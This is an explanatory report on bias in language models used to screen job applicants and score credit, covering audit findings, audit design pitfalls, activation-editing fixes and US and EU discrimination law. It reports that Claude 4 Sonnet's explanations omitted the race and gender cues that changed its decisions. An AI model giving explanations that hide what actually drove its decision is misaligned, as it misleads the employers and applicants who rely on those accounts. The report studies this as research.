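| Favoured Black-sounding names | Llama-3.1-8B (3.01), GLM-5.1 (1.60), DeepSeek-V3.1 (1.04), Qwen3.5-397B (1.04), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.70), Gemma-4-31B (0.67), GPT-4o-mini (0.61) |
| Favoured Black-sounding names, but not significantly after correction for 14 tests | Grok-4.1-fast (0.40), Gemini-2.5-flash (0.37) |
| No significant gap | Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini |

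The results for gender were similar. Across 48,048 pairs per model, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten of the 12 other models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the remaining two had no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. They did not test this in their audit, though the comparisons of models before and after post-training support it. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it also cannot show that other models of that period favoured White applicants.

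A small overall gap between Black and White applicants can hide many decisions that differ by race. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Its 3-point gap implies that it favoured the Black applicant in about 2,183 of these and the White applicant in about 1,460. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 2% of pairs.

### Why audits disagree

Other audits find larger gaps, gaps in the opposite direction, or no gaps. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task the model is given.

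A model can favour women on one question and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4, on identical résumés. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men to be hired, yet most of the models recommended paying them less. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap in November 2026, when it tested five mostly older models on salary estimates for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. An audit of interview decisions alone would have missed the pay gap.

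The men's and women's résumés in that study differed in wording as well as name. The men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues changed the wording and the personal details separately. The male-coded wording raised the estimates in all four models they tested. With the wording held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimates in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert with fairness training. Auditors who change the wording and the personal details together cannot tell gender bias from a response to wording.

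Audits that ask a model to choose between two applicants can also produce false signs of bias, because many models respond to the order of the résumés. Suppose a model picks whichever résumé comes second 70% of the time, and the auditor always puts the White applicant second. Black applicants then win 30% of comparisons and White applicants 70%, a ratio of 0.43, even though the names have no effect. Showing each pair in both orders would bring both groups to 50%. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports a case of this in 41,717 comparisons. A standard forced-choice test produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which came from the test's format and order rather than bias.

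In another November 2026 study, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb gave four recent models pairs of résumés in which one was clearly stronger. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared rating with ranking in hiring, lending and medical decisions. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction, while the choice between rating and ranking had effects nearly as large as the demographic ones.

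Some employers use a language model to summarise résumés for a person to judge. Nghiem and colleagues generated nearly a million such summaries with four models, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit. The factual sentences changed little, but the assessment sometimes changed. For one chief executive's résumé, the assessment included "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's.

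The researchers then had two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. Both judged summaries written by Gemma, whose assessments varied most. When the judges saw only the assessment, no group did noticeably better than another. But the scores for the eight name versions of the same application differed by at least two points in 14% of cases for one judge and 21% for the other. When the judges read the résumé itself, the figures were 5% and 8%. An audit that compared group averages would not detect this instability, even though the name could determine an individual's result.

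The problem mostly disappeared when the judges saw the whole summary, so it matters most for employers who rely on brief assessments. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large shift in wording, repeating the request with the same name did too. An employer could therefore catch many of these cases by running each application twice without changes and having a person review those where the wording shifts unusually far.

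Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern in résumé scores. Surnames linked to disadvantaged castes in India had no significant overall effect, but one IT résumé with two qualifications removed scored 55 under one of these surnames and 78 under another surname. Other résumés showed differences in the opposite direction.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. In simple hiring prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero with these instructions.

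The instructions were much less effective when the researchers added details a real employer might supply, such as its name, the location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumé. For Mistral Small, an openly available model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants and women. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. These results are also some of the closest available evidence on retrieval, because they show that ordinary company text can change how a model treats applicants.

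Part of the increase may come from a lower acceptance rate. Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompt but only 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. An audit in which the model accepts most applicants can therefore understate the bias at an employer that interviews one in twenty.

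Asking GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to explain their reasoning briefly before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. For one résumé, the model described government experience as transferable to the job when the applicant appeared to be a Black woman, but counted it against the applicant when he appeared to be a White man.

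Gerszberg and colleagues also found that neither asking the models to give reasons nor asking them to be fair consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so a change meant to reduce bias can alter how selective the model is.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence of race and gender inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Information about a person's race or gender often lies along a particular direction in these numbers. The method finds that direction and moves every activation to a neutral point along it. For race, it works as follows at each layer:

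1. Give the model short invented scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average its activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers that vary widely do not dominate. Rescaling the result to length 1 gives the race direction, u:

 d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)  and  u = d / |d|

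3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along that direction. The product r · u measures how far r lies along u:

 b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

4. While the model is assessing an applicant, move each activation v to the halfway point:

 v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 5 and 1 along the race direction, so the halfway point is 3. If two résumés produce activations at 4.6 and 0.8, the edit moves the first down by 1.6 and the second up by 2.2, so both end at 3. Everything at right angles to the race direction stays the same. The researchers made a similar edit for gender at the same time. Moving activations to zero instead of the halfway point left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

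The edit guarantees only that activations no longer differ along the chosen direction. If the race and gender directions overlap, applying both edits at once can make even that only approximately true. Information about race can also remain elsewhere in the activation, so an employer still has to test the model's decisions.

In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the résumé signalled race through a college alumni network instead of a name, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. The edit had some side effects, which are shown in the table.

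| Model | Score on a general knowledge test, before and after | Applicants accepted in realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. For Gemma-3 12B, however, the 13.5-point rise seems larger than needed to close the gaps, so an employer might have to adjust its cutoff after the edit. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies do not have when they use a commercial model over the internet. The tests compared only Black with White applicants and men with women, used information technology résumés, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

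### Does the model pick the better candidate?

An employer also has to check a model's validity, meaning whether it responds to relevant qualifications and ignores everything else, because a model that accepted everyone would treat all names equally but be useless for hiring. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this without relying on past hiring decisions, which may be biased. They wrote résumés that met the requirements of real job advertisements. They then either removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger version, so that one applicant in each pair was clearly better. The ranges in the table cover résumés written by two language models.

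| Model | Picked the better applicant when they differed by one qualification | By three qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Larger and newer models did better, so current models may do better still. For most models, about nine in ten errors were cases where the model failed to choose an applicant, and an employer could pass those cases to a human reviewer. The models picked the better applicant 9 percentage points less often, on average, when the résumés were real ones from an online forum.

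The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified applicants of different races or genders. The right response was to decline to choose, but most models picked someone in more than 10% of cases. When the models had to choose, they tended to pick White men least often, although GPT-5 chose all groups at nearly equal rates. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the stronger applicant but still had clear gaps between groups, so a model can be good at recognising qualifications and still be biased.

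Roy and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers can hide a failure to recognise missing qualifications. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. If removing three qualifications doesn't change the answer, changing a name may not either. A yes-or-no audit like the one by Gao and colleagues can therefore miss an effect that scores or a stricter standard would reveal.

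### Models adapted to company records

Some studies test language models that do learn from records. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared language models with conventional models on public data about incomes, reoffending and credit. They wrote each row of data as a sentence, put 16 examples in the prompt, and tried eight ways of choosing or altering the examples to reduce bias. They compared these with eight conventional mitigation methods, including adversarial debiasing and the equalized-odds correction.

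On average, the conventional methods' gaps in selection rates were 48% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, and their gaps in true positive rates were 60% smaller. The conventional methods were also 11% more accurate. Tests of four stronger models, including GPT-5, on the income data supported the same overall conclusion. Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, but they used test data with equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. On data with the natural proportions, the average gap in selection rates was more than twice as large.

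Li, Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on all the training records. Fine-tuning combined with correcting those records roughly halved the gaps compared with using examples in the prompt, but was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods. The table shows the most extreme case, predictions of reoffending from the COMPAS data. "Corrected records" are records altered to weaken the link between race and the label.

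| Model | Racial gap in selection rates (points) | Racial gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no records | 61 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 16 random examples | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on corrected records | 12 | 5 |
| Conventional models | 29 | 24 |
| Conventional models, corrected records | 8 | 6 |

Before fine-tuning on company records, GPT-4o-mini had a much wider gap in selection rates than conventional models trained on those records. Fine-tuning it on the original records removed only part of this gap. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the same records, had a gap of 23 points, so the result depends on the starting model as well as the records. Correcting the records before fine-tuning reduced the gap much more than fine-tuning on the original records.

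There is little published evidence on language models fine-tuned on a company's own hiring decisions. The hiring audits described above nearly all test general models as their developers released them. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, fine-tuned a model with feedback from a hiring platform, but they trained it to rewrite job advertisements so that the platform would match them with more diverse candidates. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general models with one built for hiring. According to Castleman and colleagues, the paper measures accuracy by overlap with people employers had already hired, so a model could score well by repeating those employers' biases.

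A company therefore cannot assume that a published audit applies to its own system. A model that slightly favours Black-sounding names when released could learn the opposite preference from a company's past decisions. To check, the company can run the same matched pairs through the original and fine-tuned versions, using its real prompt, documents and cutoff. If the gap changes, fine-tuning has probably changed how the model responds to names.

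Matched pairs cannot find every bias in the records, because both applications in a pair contain the same experience. In the promotion example, a model fine-tuned on the managers' records would mark down both versions of a night worker's résumé equally, so the company would still need outside evidence about its labels.

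## What does the law require, and does a passed audit protect a firm?

US employment law does not require a firm's model to satisfy any fairness metric. A good audit result is only evidence the firm can offer if someone sues. The main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids both disparate treatment and disparate impact because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A firm can therefore be sued over a model that disadvantages a group, and also over the way it corrected the model.

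### How a disparate-impact claim proceeds

*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) outlines the traditional procedure. An applicant must first show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose or, in Title VII's terms, that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available, less discriminatory alternative.

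Suppose a company's model recommends 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants for interview. If the rejected applicants cannot separate the effects of the model's variables, Title VII lets them challenge the model as a whole. The company would probably respond with a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do better at the job. The applicants could then present a second model that predicts performance equally well and recommends more Black applicants.

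If performance records are biased, a validation study that relies on them will be biased too. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied. A company that validates a model against managers' ratings has the same weakness in its defence.

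### Why passing the four-fifths rule is not a defence

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and is not part of Title VII. The agencies generally treat a failure as evidence of adverse impact, which is the first thing a claim must show. Passing does not guarantee that an employer will win, and one that fails can still win by justifying the practice.

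In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 99% of white police officers and cadets passed a hair drug test, as did more than 98% of Black ones. The ratio of Black to white pass rates was about 0.99, but the difference was statistically significant over eight years of tests. A federal appeals court held that this difference was enough for the first step and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the test was justified.

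A balanced final result is no defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other Black candidates did not make up for an unjustified barrier. A firm that corrects its overall hiring rate at the interview stage can therefore still be sued if an earlier screening model rejects one group more often.

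An audit also covers only certain groups, jobs and dates. Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring vendor that passed the four-fifths rule across all positions combined but failed it for many individual positions.

### When a correction is itself discrimination

In 1991, Congress forbade employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cutoffs and the randomised correction for equalized odds both do this. An employer that used either on a hiring test would almost certainly break the law, even if the method preserved accuracy. Even if a court decided that a model's résumé score was not a "test", giving otherwise identical applicants different decisions because of race would be disparate treatment. Lenders face a similar problem, because the Equal Credit Opportunity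 Act forbids them to discriminate by race or sex.

The law is less settled on techniques that use race only in training, such as reweighing or the reductions method. The finished model may give the same score to any two people with the same record, but the developer used race to choose its weights.

The leading case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). On a promotion exam in New Haven, Connecticut, 58% of white firefighters and 32% of Black firefighters passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment. To justify discarding the results, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case, and a poor ratio alone was not enough. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution's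 guarantee of equal protection also forbade what the city did (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Justice Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection".

On the stricter reading, any decision made to improve a racial ratio counts as a racial decision. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) took this approach in an opinion of 9 June 2026, in which it called the Uniform Guidelines' interpretation of Title VII unconstitutional. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), the office also concluded that race-conscious hiring preferences adopted to avoid liability violate equal protection. This reasoning would put a developer at legal risk for retraining a model until its selection rates match across racial groups, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race.

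On the more permissive reading, removing an unfair barrier is different from giving a group an advantage. In *Ricci* itself, the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Pauline Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that using race to find and remove a model's flaws is not a preference. On this view, a white applicant whom a flawed model would have favoured has no right to keep that advantage. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) also defends disparate-impact liability, saying it has led employers to set more rigorous selection standards.

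Both readings rule out separate cutoffs in hiring tests but leave room for choosing a better model. Even the Office of Legal Counsel would let a plaintiff win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, and it would make little sense for the law to penalise a firm for refusing such a model and also forbid the firm to choose it. A firm takes a greater legal risk when it gives up accuracy to reach a target ratio. Replacing a bad label is the easiest correction to defend. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients has a good reason to predict illness instead of cost, whatever the effect on the racial mix.

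### The federal retreat from enforcement

Congress has not repealed disparate-impact liability, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close nearly all pending charges based only on unintentional discrimination. The workers were to receive letters giving them 90 days to sue.

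The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would make such suits much harder to win if courts adopted it. The table compares the opinion's reading, as Knappenberger and the National Law Review describe it, with the traditional steps.

| Step | Traditional rule | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A specific practice caused a significant disparity | The applicant must also show that outside factors or other practices did not cause it |
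| Justification | The employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary | The law presumes that practices are job-related, and a rational or helpful one is enough |
| Alternative | The applicant must identify a less discriminatory alternative | It must also be equally effective, taking cost and ease of administration into account |

Under the second standard, an employer could probably defend a model that copied biased performance ratings, because ratings have a plausible connection to the job. Christopher Patrick, a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, says the opinion significantly shifts the government's position but does not change the statute. Courts do not have to follow the opinion.

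The EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on the guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the withdrawal does not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action plans.

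The four-fifths rule may lose its official status at the EEOC. The agency plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines and, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported target dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. The agency had not issued a final rule at the time of that report. Other agencies could keep the Guidelines, and courts could still hear statistical evidence of disparities without them.

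The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, effective 21 July 2026. Lawsuits are challenging the change. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, it argues that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies consider race.

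### What remains under state law and private suits

Duane Morris' *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* advises employers to keep auditing, because disparate impact remains unlawful under federal and state law and workers can still sue. But private suits are a weak substitute for a regulator, because applicants often do not know that an employer used a model. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives this as one likely reason there have been few cases so far.

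States can also act, as Massachusetts did when it settled with the student lender Earnest while federal agencies were withdrawing from such cases. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

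Under California employment regulations in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether a firm tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the firm responded. A careful audit can therefore help a firm's defence, but ignoring a problem the audit found can damage it.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems regularly. The state has replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to decisions made with a model.

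### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

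The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio (the "impact ratio" in the city's rules) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The law does not require audits for age or disability bias, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied with the audit requirement and can keep using the tool. However, the published figure could help an applicant who sues under Title VII.

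An audit can also combine data from several employers. An employer may rely on a combined audit if it supplied its own data to the auditor or has never used the tool. A vendor's customers can therefore comply with the law without learning how the tool treats their own applicants.

Few employers publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others may still have been following the law, because some may not use such tools, and each firm decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. This discretion gives a firm with a poor ratio a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

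The city has done little to check compliance. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls.

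### The European Union

The EU's AI Act will impose duties on companies before anyone complains. From 2 December 2027, its rules for high-risk systems will cover tools for hiring, managing workers and scoring people's credit. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them and added Article 4a, which permits the processing of sensitive data to correct bias. Systems already on the market by the new date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

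A company that develops a high-risk system will have to examine its training data for likely biases, manage the system's risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Developers of hiring and credit systems can usually assess their own compliance. Employers that use a hiring system will have to assign trained staff to oversee it and tell applicants that they use it. Lenders will have to assess a credit system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

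The Act does not set a maximum disparity, and complying with it does not settle a discrimination claim. Employers must already comply with EU equality law, which forbids neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage unless those practices are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruiting software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that he claims to have applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools, without success. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its models on data about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past discrimination. They say Mobley's degree from Morehouse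 College, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and disputes the claim about training. It says that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that the plaintiffs could sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but she rejected their claims of intentional discrimination. In June 2026 she held that California law can make Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring, even when the applicant and the job are outside California. This liability does not depend on whether Workday's customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Workday's tools can penalise signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American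 plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), she treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy and rejected the argument that its effects might vary too much between employers. More than 15,000 people have joined. On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to approve broader class actions.

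Workday opposed them on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the case covers three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on. It also says that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison reveals little about bias because, on figures the plaintiffs cite, more than nine in ten applications handled by Workday's recruiting software in 2024 ended without an offer (more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers). To find a disparity, an expert would need to compare rates for each group.

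The data for that comparison is hard to obtain because Workday runs the software but its customers control the applicants' records. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data, while some of those customers were telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

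The magistrate judge also let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could keep this protection even if it told the public that it tests its tools. But a firm that wants to use its test results as a defence in court would normally have to disclose them.

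In her latest reported ruling, in July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). She will hear arguments on the group claims on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

An employer that buys a vendor's model remains responsible for its own hiring, whatever the outcome of the lawsuit against Workday. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* reports that Baltimore County, a Workday customer, says its own staff review qualifications and make the decisions. Staff may make the final decisions, but a ranking can still influence which applications they read first, or at all. To find out whether it does, each employer needs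 to link the vendor's scores to its own applicants and compare results job by job.
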